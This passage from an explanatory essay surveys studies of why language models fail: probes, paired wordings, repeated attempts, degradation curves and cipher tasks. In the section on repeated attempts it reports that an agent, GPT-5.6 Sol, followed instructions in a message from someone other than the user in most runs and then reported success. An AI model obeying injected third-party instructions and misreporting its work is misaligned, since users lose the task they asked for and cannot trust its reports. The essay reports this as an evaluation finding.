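If so, this would be a clear case of a representation that is present but unused. But each probe was trained on only 13 prompts, one for each number of apples from 3 to 15. In every prompt, the number of apples was also the number of words in the list, and it determined the length of the prompt. A probe that measured the position of the last token would have scored just as well. Venkatesh trained other probes on lists of different words, but the number to predict was again the length of the list. A list of six apples and four other words would separate the two quantities, since a probe for apples should output six and a probe for length should output ten.

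Qwen2.5-3B counted ten apples correctly, but it still answered 10 when a banana replaced the fifth one. A model that reports the length of the list would give the same answers. Qwen2.5-3B can't be doing only that, though, because it answered 0 when every word was "banana".

The activations entering the late block also don't look much like a finished count. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens gave "12" at that point for every list tested between 7 and 15 words long, so even before the block acted, the model wasn't about to give the right answer. Both readings can be correct if the activations carried the count in a form that the output layer doesn't use, but then the model still had to convert it.

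Venkatesh then switched off the block. If it had been the only obstacle, the model should have given the right count. In Llama-3.2-1B, the answer for ten apples was still 8, and the answer for both twelve and fifteen apples changed from 8 to 16. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Venkatesh replaced a similar block's output with the block's average output for lists of different words. The model then counted nine and eleven apples correctly, but answered 11 for ten, 13 for twelve and 14 for fifteen.

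These interventions show that the blocks affect the answer. The larger model's new answers were also mostly closer to the truth than its usual 14, so some information about the length or the count was getting through. But the interventions would show that the block was keeping a correct count from reaching the answer only if removing the block restored the right answer for nearly every length.

There is better evidence that the larger Llama model can count. It gave the right answer for ten apples when commas, new lines or vertical bars separated them. This suggests that it has a counting procedure, at least for ten items, but the procedure may never have reached a correct count when only spaces separated the words.

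### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

A larger experiment compared probes with models' answers one sample at a time. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used formal planning problems, such as moving goods between cities by truck and aeroplane. Some questions were about what changes after an action, and others were about which facts could ever become true. The researchers showed Qwen3.5 models a candidate answer and asked whether it was valid. They also trained a probe to predict the candidate answer's validity from the models' activations.

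On average, the probe was right on 66% of samples and the models on 50%. The breakdown below follows from these averages and the two error rates in the bottom row.

| | Probe right (%) | Probe wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 34 | 16 |
| Model wrong | 32 | 18 |

Huang and colleagues call the 32% "externalization failures", because the activations seem to contain the right judgment but the models don't express it. They call the ability "latent absent" in the 18% where both were wrong. If this interpretation is right, most failures happened because the models didn't express a correct judgment that their activations contained.

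The table is also almost exactly what we would see if the probe's successes were independent of the models' successes. If a probe is right on 66% of samples and a model is wrong on 50%, we would expect the probe to be right and the model wrong on 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of samples, and both to be wrong on 17%. The probe was right on 64% of the samples that the models got wrong and 68% of those they got right. The results show that some information about validity is readable on failures, about as much as on successes, but they don't show that the models made a correct judgment and then lost it on 32% of samples.

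Some of the 32% must be luck, because the probe chooses between only two options. Suppose it guesses whenever it finds no information, and guesses right half the time. Since both the model and the probe were wrong on 18% of samples, the probe should have guessed right on about another 18% where the model was wrong. That leaves about 14% in which the probe found information that the model's answer didn't reflect.

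Luck explains much less on the task of predicting what an action changes. The probe was right on 88% of samples, and on 45% it was right but the model answered incorrectly. Since the probe was wrong on only 12% of samples, lucky guesses should account for no more than about another 12%. The activations clearly contained a lot of information relevant to the correct judgment. But the researchers trained the probe on correct labels, so it may have learned to work out the judgment from facts that the model had represented separately and never combined.

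The researchers also tested whether the probe's results helped predict which of the model's failures could be fixed. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of the facts that could become true, which raised its accuracy on one task from 56.9% to 70.0%. They had predicted that the list would mainly fix failures where the probe was also wrong, because the model seemed to lack the ability in those cases. It fixed 14.3% of those failures and 12.2% of the ones where the probe was right, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The probe's results were therefore little help in predicting which failures the list would fix.

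### Right working and a wrong answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, we can sometimes find the right result in the text, without using a probe. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, gave models logical operators with invented names, such as TARN, which is true only when both its inputs are false. Each prompt defined the operator and asked for the result of a chain of up to ten operations.

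On chains of seven operations, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers to 450 problems. In all 31, it worked through every step correctly, found that the last step was true, and then answered false. Rao and colleagues showed the same working to Claude in new conversations and asked what the last step had computed. Claude was right every time, and GPT-4o was right about 30 of the 31. On a new set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors with the usual prompt and none when the prompt made it look up each step in the operator's table.

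In these failures, the model had computed the right value and could use it, since the value appeared in the working from which it produced its answer. This is more convincing evidence than a successful probe, because the model wrote the value itself, whereas researchers extract a value from a probe by training it on the right answers.

The experiment shows less about why the last step failed. The researchers didn't read any activations, so they couldn't identify what overrode the result. The usual prompt also told models to answer only "True" or "False", which conflicts with writing out seven steps. The prompt that removed the errors also removed this conflict. In many of the failures, the models probably gave the right and wrong answers similar probabilities. When the researchers ran the 31 problems again, still choosing the most probable token each time, only 46% failed in the same way.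 The overall rate of such failures barely changed, at 57 in 900.

A model can also fail this test without having computed the right result internally. On chains of two TARN operations, GPT-4o usually answered at once and was right 33% of the time. When Rao and colleagues told it to show its working, it was right every time. It could evidently apply the operator, but in the failing runs it had probably never computed the value it needed. If so, a probe would not have found that value, even though the model could do the task.

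### When a probe finds nothing

An unsuccessful probe, like a successful one, proves less than it seems to. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model represents the option it is about to reject. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had to choose between two actions that led through several states to different rewards. Sion trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to identify a state on the rejected path.

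The task came in pairs of slightly different worlds, and the probe was right about both worlds in only 2.0% of pairs, compared with about 2.8% for random guessing. A baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 19.5%. These results could easily have led someone to conclude that Gemma didn't represent the rejected path.

But Sion found that this kind of probe couldn't reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. The probe used the model's out-of-context representation of each label, which apparently wasn't enough to match the label to the model's activations. The probe's failure was therefore no evidence about the rejected path.

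A probe that used each label's activations in context did much better, identifying the state on the rejected path in both worlds for about 69% of pairs. This result was also ambiguous, because there were only two candidates at that depth, one on each path. A control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other one was right for 82% of pairs.

Sion then redesigned the task so that elimination wouldn't work. The rejected path now had two possible continuations, and paired worlds differed in which one led to a reward. Before interpreting a failure, Sion required the probe to pass tests on information about the chosen path. The probe identified the first state on that path, out of 12 candidates, 88.6% of the time. For the rejected path, it was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.18).

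This failure is much more informative, though still limited. The 95% interval for the probe's accuracy ran from 48.0% to 55.7%, so this probe probably couldn't read the rejected path well in these conditions. But it was right 70.3% of the time when the prompt gave its rules in a different order, and another kind of probe might also succeed where this one failed.

Sion analysed only runs in which Gemma chose correctly, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about failures, but interpreting failures requires the same care. If a probe can't find the number base in a model that fails at base-9 addition, we first need to know whether the probe could have detected the base. Researchers could test the probe on prompts where the model does use the base, such as Wu and colleagues' question about which number comes after 28.

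### What each claim about the inside requires

A wrong base-9 sum might support any of the four claims. To decide between them, researchers need to know whether the base can be read from the model's internal state in the failing run, whether the model uses that state when it succeeds, and whether it uses it in the failing run.

| Claim | Readable in the failing run? | Used when the model succeeds? | Used in the failing run? |
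|---|---|---|---|
| The base is not represented | No | Yes, if it ever succeeds | No |
| It is represented but not used | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is used together with surface features | Yes | Yes | Yes, but irrelevant features also matter |
| It is used correctly, and another step fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The absence of a representation is the hardest thing to establish. The words "base 9" always leave some trace in the activations, so researchers would have to show that the model lacks a usable state marking nine as the number at which to carry. They would need several probes that reliably find this state when the model succeeds but find nothing at any layer of the failing run. None of the studies of failures described above meets this standard.

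A successful probe on a failing run isn't enough to show that a representation is present but unused. Researchers should also show that changing the representation alters the model's answers in runs where the model succeeds. Otherwise, the probe may have found a by-product that the model never uses, like the length of a list of apples. Researchers should then make the same change in the failing run. If they change the represented base from nine to eight and the model still answers 89 to 27 + 62, it isn't using the base there. In the counting and planning studies, researchers found readable information in failing runs, but they didn't run these tests of whether the models used it.

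If the model uses the base together with surface features, changing the base state in the failing run should affect the answer, and so should changing a state that carries something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question. The closest evidence comes from the task heads, whose strength varied with the wording. Increasing that strength repaired some answers. Amplifying the failing run's own signal would be stronger evidence, because the repair would then depend on something the run already contained.

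If the model uses the base correctly and another step fails, switching the base should change even its wrong answers to fit the new base. For example, if the model drops the first carry, switching the internal state from nine to eight without changing the prompt should change its answer from 80 to 101. Repairing the carry should then produce the right answer without any change to the base. Claude's correct working is the nearest example, although that evidence comes from the text rather than the activations.

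## Which patterns of errors separate the explanations

Outsiders can study most leading models only through their answers. An accuracy score doesn't record which problems a model failed, whether it fails them every time, or what wrong answers it gave. Explanations that predict the same score can still make different predictions about these details.

### The same problem in two wordings

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested six GPT and Qwen models on problems about people standing in a line. Each problem gives clues about neighbours in random order, such as "James is in front of Andrew", and then asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. They wrote 200 problems for each of nine line lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people, and made two versions of each problem. In the second version, they restated some of the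 clues in reverse ("Andrew is behind James") and reshuffled them, but kept the same question and answer.

Let R be the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then

R + D + U = 1

mean accuracy = R + U/2

The U/2 term is there because a pair with one right answer counts as half. Mean accuracy therefore doesn't determine R. For a model that scores 70% on each version, R could be as high as 70%, when the model solves the same problems in both wordings, or as low as 40%, when it solves each of the remaining problems in exactly one wording.

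As the lines grew from 4 people to 1,024, GPT-4.1's mean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 73.1%, and R fell from 97.0% to 56.8%. With the longest lines, GPT-4.1 got one version right and the other wrong on 32.7% of the problems (U).

We can compare the observed U of 32.7% with its expected value under two simple accounts. Suppose GPT-4.1 always answered 46% of the longest problems correctly, however they were worded, and answered the rest at random. Its mean accuracy would be 73%, and U would be about 27%. If it instead had a 73% chance of answering any version of any problem correctly, its mean accuracy would be the same, but U would be about 39%. The observed value is roughly halfway between the two. With only 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 6.5 points either way, so the result doesn't clearly exclude either account, though a larger sample could.

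Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the first version and 72.0% on the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But over 1,800 pairs, its answer went from right to wrong 278 times and from wrong to right 314 times.

Many of the changes in GPT-5-mini's answers, in both directions, were probably due to chance. When Jiang and Zhai sent it exactly the same prompt twice, it gave the same answer only 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% across the two wordings. About three-quarters of the disagreement between wordings might therefore have occurred without any rewording. GPT-4.1 was much more consistent, giving the same answer 96.4% of the time on identical prompts and 87.9% across wordings, so rewording probably caused most of its changes. These comparisons are rough, because Jiang and Zhai repeated only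 the first wording, and a model's answers may vary more on the second.

### Vocabulary and reasoning effort

Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the first version from 93.1% to 70.9%, but raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 81.4% to 86.2%. A procedure that depended only on the order of the people would have been equally accurate with either pair of words.

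GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left-and-right problems, although "yes" was correct for only half of them. The model might have been unable to work out the order and answered "yes" by default, or it might have worked out the order but had a tendency to answer "yes" that overrode the result.

The researchers also examined the internal representations of a smaller model with the same tendency, Qwen3.5-9B. On lines of up to 32 people, it answered "yes" to 96% of the first versions, yet a probe could separate problems whose correct answer was "yes" from the others almost perfectly. This is consistent with a habit overriding usable information. It doesn't rule out earlier mistakes in how the model represented the problem, and the probe became much less accurate on longer lines.

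Unfamiliar words didn't always cause trouble. Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% when the clues used an invented comparison, "more zorbic than". But when the clues used the invented directions "vorpward of" and "morpward of", which the prompt explained were opposites, no model was much more consistent across the two versions than we would expect from its overall tendency to say "yes".

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on lines of up to 1,024 people from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% at high reasoning effort on the first version, and from 82.6% to 99.4% on the second. Testing it only without reasoning would have badly underestimated its ability.

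Failures reappeared when the lines had 2,048 people. At high effort, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% on the first version and 65.0% on the second. These scores and its rate of agreement imply that it went from right to wrong on about 31% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 2%. GPT-5-mini's changes in the two directions had nearly cancelled out, but GPT-5.4's imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance.

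Length may not have been the only cause. In the shorter problems, the researchers reversed each clue within one continuous stretch of the line. At 2,048 people, they reversed each clue with a probability of one half, so clues in both directions were mixed along the whole line. GPT-5.4's high score on the first version suggests that it could usually handle the length alone. The mixture, or the mixture combined with the length, probably caused most of the drop in accuracy.

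A model can be consistent because it gets both versions of a problem wrong. On the same 2,048-person problems, GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 82.5% of pairs at low effort and 67.0% at high effort, largely because at low effort it got both versions wrong about a third of the time.

### What the paired results leave open

Jiang and Zhai distinguish building a representation of a problem from drawing a conclusion from that representation. They write that paired answers "do not by themselves locate a failure in either internal reasoning stage". GPT-4.1 could get the second version wrong because it misinterpreted "behind", or because it interpreted every clue correctly but left one out when drawing its conclusion.

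The task also allows a shortcut. The people at the front and back of the line each appear in only one clue. Since the question is always about these two people, a model that finds either clue can answer without working out the rest of the line. Failures on long lines are therefore poor evidence that a model can't chain many steps together, because it may just have trouble finding one clue among a thousand.

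High consistency and high accuracy together don't prove that a model has the abstraction either. In an early version of the test, the list of names at the top of each problem happened to match the order of the line. After training on such problems, Qwen3.5-9B got at least 99% right in both wordings, at every length up to 2,048. When the researchers shuffled the names, it scored 62.3% on the first wording and 66.1% on the second. The model had largely learned to read the answer off the list. Reversing the clues didn't interfere with that, so what R can show depends on which changes researchers make to the problems.

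### Failing every time and failing sometimes

Repeating a test can separate some of the five explanations given earlier for a drop from 90% to 60%. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) illustrates this with a similar case, adapted from work by Laban and colleagues. A model makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. In the standard version, it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth, so it succeeds on 90% of attempts. The table shows three ways its score could fall to 60%.

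| | Tasks solved on every attempt | Tasks solved on some attempts | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version (90%) | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Capability falls (60%) | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Reliability falls (60%) | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Both fall (60%) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If capability falls, the model fails some tasks on every attempt and still solves the others every time, as we would expect from a procedure that covers only some kinds of problem. A model that has become less reliable can still do everything it could do before, but not every time. Random slips or a weak internal signal could cause this. If a model had an independent 60% chance of success on every attempt, we would expect it to solve about 97% of tasks at least once in four attempts and only 13% all four times.

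The split works badly when guessing is easy. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would get 94% of them right at least once in four attempts. The split also requires the model's answers to vary. If a program always picks the most probable token, a second attempt will usually give the same answer as the first, so it adds little information.

Lia and Roy Dipta applied the split to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software, in this case simulated apps such as email and payments. They then altered the tasks by adding up to four hazards, including a message from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task, and an action that failed without any indication of whether it had gone through. With all four hazards present, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 92.5% to 29.5%, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts fell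 from 96.1% to 44.0%. It also became less reliable, as the gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time grew from 9 to 27 percentage points.

All 13 models that made four attempts lost more capability than reliability by this measure, but "capability" is a misleading word for what they lost. When the only hazard was a message from somebody else, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in it in more than two-thirds of the runs in which it saw the message, then reported success. It could still do the original task but was consistently doing a different one. Consistent failure is therefore evidence against random slips, but not against the possibility that the model has a procedure for the task and something else overrides it.

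Training can change reliability and sensitivity to wording by different amounts. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems with other vocabularies, using reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. On the front-and-behind problems, agreement between the model's answers to identical prompts rose from 64.8% to 93.7%, but agreement across wordings rose only from 57.3% to 73.3%. Training removed most of the random variation, and the remaining disagreement came mainly from the wording.

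### How accuracy falls as the change grows

Most tests compare a standard problem with one changed version. A degradation curve plots accuracy against increasingly large changes, and its shape can reveal more than a single drop. A smooth decline is consistent with independent slips at each step, while accuracy that holds steady and then falls sharply is consistent with a procedure that works only on a limited range of problems.

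In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) produced curves of this sort from the 100 school maths problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The test set had 4,473 altered problems, covering seven kinds of change at five levels. For five kinds (rewording, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences and extra background), the level depended on how much of the text had changed. The other two were conflicting instructions and changes that made the question unanswerable.

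The four models were older and included OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged across all the changes, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5, with most of the drop at that last level. On a graph, o4-mini appears to handle small changes well but to be much less accurate on large ones.

The sharp fall in the average came mainly from the unanswerable questions at level 5, which had an impossible premise. The right response was to point out the problem, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7% or 8% of the time. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The five levels of unanswerable questions were five different types of question, so the fall is weak evidence of how the models respond to larger amounts of the same change.

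The separate curves are more useful. Golsefid defined a collapse point as the first level at which accuracy fell below 80% of the model's score on the original problems. O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash never collapsed on the five kinds of change that only altered the wording, format or background, but they did collapse under the most explicit conflicting instructions. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, and phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, collapsed at the second level of typing errors.

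Collapse points are usually less stable than the overall shape of a curve. Jiang and Zhai decided not to report similar thresholds after simulating repeats of their experiment. GPT-5 had first fallen below 85% consistency at a certain length, but a new set of 200 pairs per length would have given the same length only half the time, because the model's consistency was so close to 85%.

### Ciphers and three sources of error

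Researchers can learn more from a curve if they first work out what each explanation predicts. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, did this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter words one letter at a time.

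These models are now old, but the task suits the purpose unusually well because the most familiar shift is also the hardest. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. It takes 13 steps in either direction, while a shift of 25 takes only one because a model can move one place forward instead of 25 back.

The researchers worked out the pattern that each way of solving the task would produce:

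- A perfect procedure would get everything right.
- A procedure with some chance of error at each step would do worse as the shift rose to 13, then better again up to 25.
- Memorisation would produce a spike at 13.
- A preference for likely text would make common words easier than nonsense words.

GPT-4's errors showed signs of the last three explanations together. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose to 12, jumped at 13, and was high again at 25. At a shift of 13, it decoded 70% of the common words and 26% of the nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw".

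To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a logistic regression. In simplified form, it was

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁·(log probability of the answer) + β₂·(frequency of the shift) + β₃·min(k, 26 − k) + controls

Here p is the probability of a right answer, k is the size of the shift, and min(k, 26 − k) is the fewest steps needed to shift each letter. The probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps all had clear effects (p-value < 10⁻¹⁵ for each). A regression like this can show that several factors matter at once, but not that each has its own mechanism inside the model.

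With a shift of 20, GPT-4 sometimes moved letters 6 places back, as though the shift were 6. The correct move was 6 places forward, so it had apparently taken the shorter route around the alphabet in the wrong direction. Guessing letters wouldn't produce a second peak at exactly that position.

GPT-4's final answers also didn't always match the letters it had just written. The table covers 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings, each with a shift of 13.

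| | Common words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|
| Letters right, final answer right | 15 | 7 |
| Letters right, final answer wrong | 1 | 9 |
| Letters wrong, final answer right | 55 | 19 |
| Letters wrong, final answer wrong | 29 | 65 |

For most of the common words GPT-4 got right, it made a mistake in the letters but still wrote the correct word because it favored likely words. On nonsense strings, the same tendency could turn correct letters into a wrong answer. Its score on common words therefore overstated how well it could carry out the steps.

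Prabhakar and colleagues rightly treat the spike in accuracy at a shift of 13 as evidence of memorisation, but the spike alone doesn't show what GPT-4 memorised. GPT-4 got 26 of the nonsense strings right with a shift of 13 and only 8 with a shift of 4. It is unlikely to have seen these strings encoded before, so it may have memorised which letter stands for which when the shift is 13. Such a table would be tied to one shift but would work for any string of letters, so the same pattern of errors can be evidence of both memorisation and an abstraction over words.

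### Which problems survive, and what the wrong answers look like

Later studies applied the same approach to individual questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that models use shortcuts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, based partly on which questions the models could still answer with the nouns removed. A model that uses shortcuts should do better on questions it could answer from the second sentence alone, and should lose this advantage when researchers remove the words that give the answer away, such as "not".

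In the three models that performed best without nouns, accuracy did fall less on those questions than on the others, but it fell more on them when the small grammatical words were removed. All eight models also kept more of their accuracy on new questions with the usual clues than on new questions written without them.

The same experiment shows why researchers should check how often a model gives each answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the questions in one set. By ordinary accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing, but the figure rose to 49% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its general preference for that answer. A good part of the drop therefore came from a shift toward one answer rather than a loss of information.

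*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies a test like Harding and Sharadin's to models that give the right answer to a maths problem without writing any working. A model that has memorised the answer should still give it after a small edit that changes the problem's meaning, but might not after a rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

Even when a pattern excludes one explanation, several others may remain. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removes examples from puzzles in which people have to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language. Some of the models' answers couldn't have come from the remaining examples. The models might have memorised the published solutions or guessed from what they knew about more common languages, and the paper doesn't settle which.

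The type of wrong answer can also distinguish failures that produce similar scores. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 54 models on lists in which values kept changing. When later values interfered with an earlier one, about half of the errors were failures to give any value. When earlier values interfered with a later one, 56% of the errors were older values from the right category. Missing answers are harder to interpret, but an old value suggests that the model stored the information and picked the wrong item, much as "89" in base 9 suggests that a familiar answer displaced the correct one.

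People and models can also get matching scores while making different errors. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), people and models had to recall strings of digits. Under one set of conditions, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models often repeated the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do. Failing the same trials is weak evidence that people and models fail for the same reason.

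### Children who fail an easier question

The best evidence comes from cases where rival explanations predict different patterns of errors before anyone collects the data. A good example is the true-belief task, which some children fail even though they pass the false-belief task. In one version, a character puts a toy duck in a box, leaves and comes back. She then watches somebody move the duck to another box, and the children have to say where she will look for it.

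In two explanations, the children who fail don't fully understand belief. The first is that they follow a rule that people who have missed something will be wrong. This predicts failures only when the character has missed something relevant, and she hadn't missed anything relevant here. The second is that they can't keep track of what someone knows about an object with two identities, such as a pen that is also a rattle. This predicts failures only with objects of that kind.

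The third explanation was that the children do understand belief but find the question so easy that they suspect a trick. It predicts failures with both kinds of object, mainly among children who pass the false-belief task. It also predicts that the failures will disappear if the question has an obvious point.

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy found the pattern the third explanation predicts. In a study of 171 people, 3-year-olds and 10-year-olds usually passed, while children between 4 and 6 did worse than chance, whatever the kind of object. Children who did better on false beliefs tended to do worse on true ones (a correlation of −0.42). The researchers then added a second character who had missed the move, which made it natural to ask what each character believed. With this change, 4- and 6-year-olds did better than chance, and the correlation became positive, at about 0.5.

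The correlations showed whether individual children answered consistently, which the average scores couldn't. In a smaller study of 23 children, most were either right both times or wrong both times, but the group's average score was no better or worse than chance, just as it would be if everyone had been guessing.

This result is strong evidence against the two explanations that the researchers tested. They acknowledge that someone could still propose another explanation in which the children lack the concept. Similarly, a pattern of errors in a language model can rule out a particular claim that the model lacks an abstraction, without ruling out others that someone might propose later.

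### When two models fail in opposite ways

Psychologists who study brain damage often look for a double dissociation, in which one patient fails task A but can do task B, and another patient fails B but can do A. The first patient might fail A just because it is harder than B, but the second patient makes that explanation much less likely. Many researchers have gone further and concluded that the two tasks use separate parts of the mind.

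The degradation curves show one such pattern. On a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 85% with typing errors and 68% with irrelevant sentences, while Phi4-mini scored 47% and 73%. Neither change is harder for every model, so at least two factors must affect the scores.

This doesn't show that the models have separate modules for reading misspelt words and ignoring distractions. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut studied an artificial neural network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. It had no separate components for concrete words such as "table" and abstract words such as "truth". Yet it showed a double dissociation, in which some kinds of damage harmed its reading of abstract words more and others harmed its reading of concrete words more.

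Plaut also found that equal amounts of damage had different effects from case to case. If researchers publish only their most striking cases, they may mistake extreme patients for typical ones. Comparisons of language models carry the same risk. With four models and seven kinds of change, some pair is likely to show opposite weaknesses, and the models also differ in size, design and training data. A dissociation is more convincing if researchers predict it and then find it again on new problems.

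The table lists the patterns discussed in this section and earlier ones, with the explanations each makes more or less likely. None is conclusive alone, and several can occur in the same model.

| Pattern | Makes more likely | Makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stays the same after a change that should alter it | A memorised answer or habit; a variable that the model doesn't represent or use | A procedure that used the new information in that run |
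| Wrong answers fit the new rule except for one slip, such as 80 for 27 + 62 in base 9 | Correct use of the rule, followed by a mistake at another step | Failure to represent the rule |
| Answers change between wordings about as often as on identical prompts | Random variation between attempts | A large effect of wording |
| Answers change between wordings far more often than on identical prompts, mostly from right to wrong | A step that depends on the wording | Random variation alone |
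| The same problems fail on every attempt | A procedure with limited coverage; a habit that reliably overrides it | Occasional random slips |
| Most problems succeed on some attempts, and guessing rarely works | A procedure with random slips; a weak internal signal | A completely missing procedure |
| Accuracy falls smoothly as the number of steps rises | A chance of error at each step | Stored answers alone |
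| Accuracy jumps on a common case that is also hard | Memorisation of something specific to that case | A procedure that treats all cases alike |
| One answer becomes far more common than it should be | A bias in the output that hides usable information; guessing with a default | A drop caused by random errors alone |
| Questions with a known giveaway survive, and fail once the giveaway is gone | A shortcut | A robust abstraction as the source of the earlier success |
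| Two models have opposite weaknesses | More than one factor affecting the scores | A single scale of difficulty |
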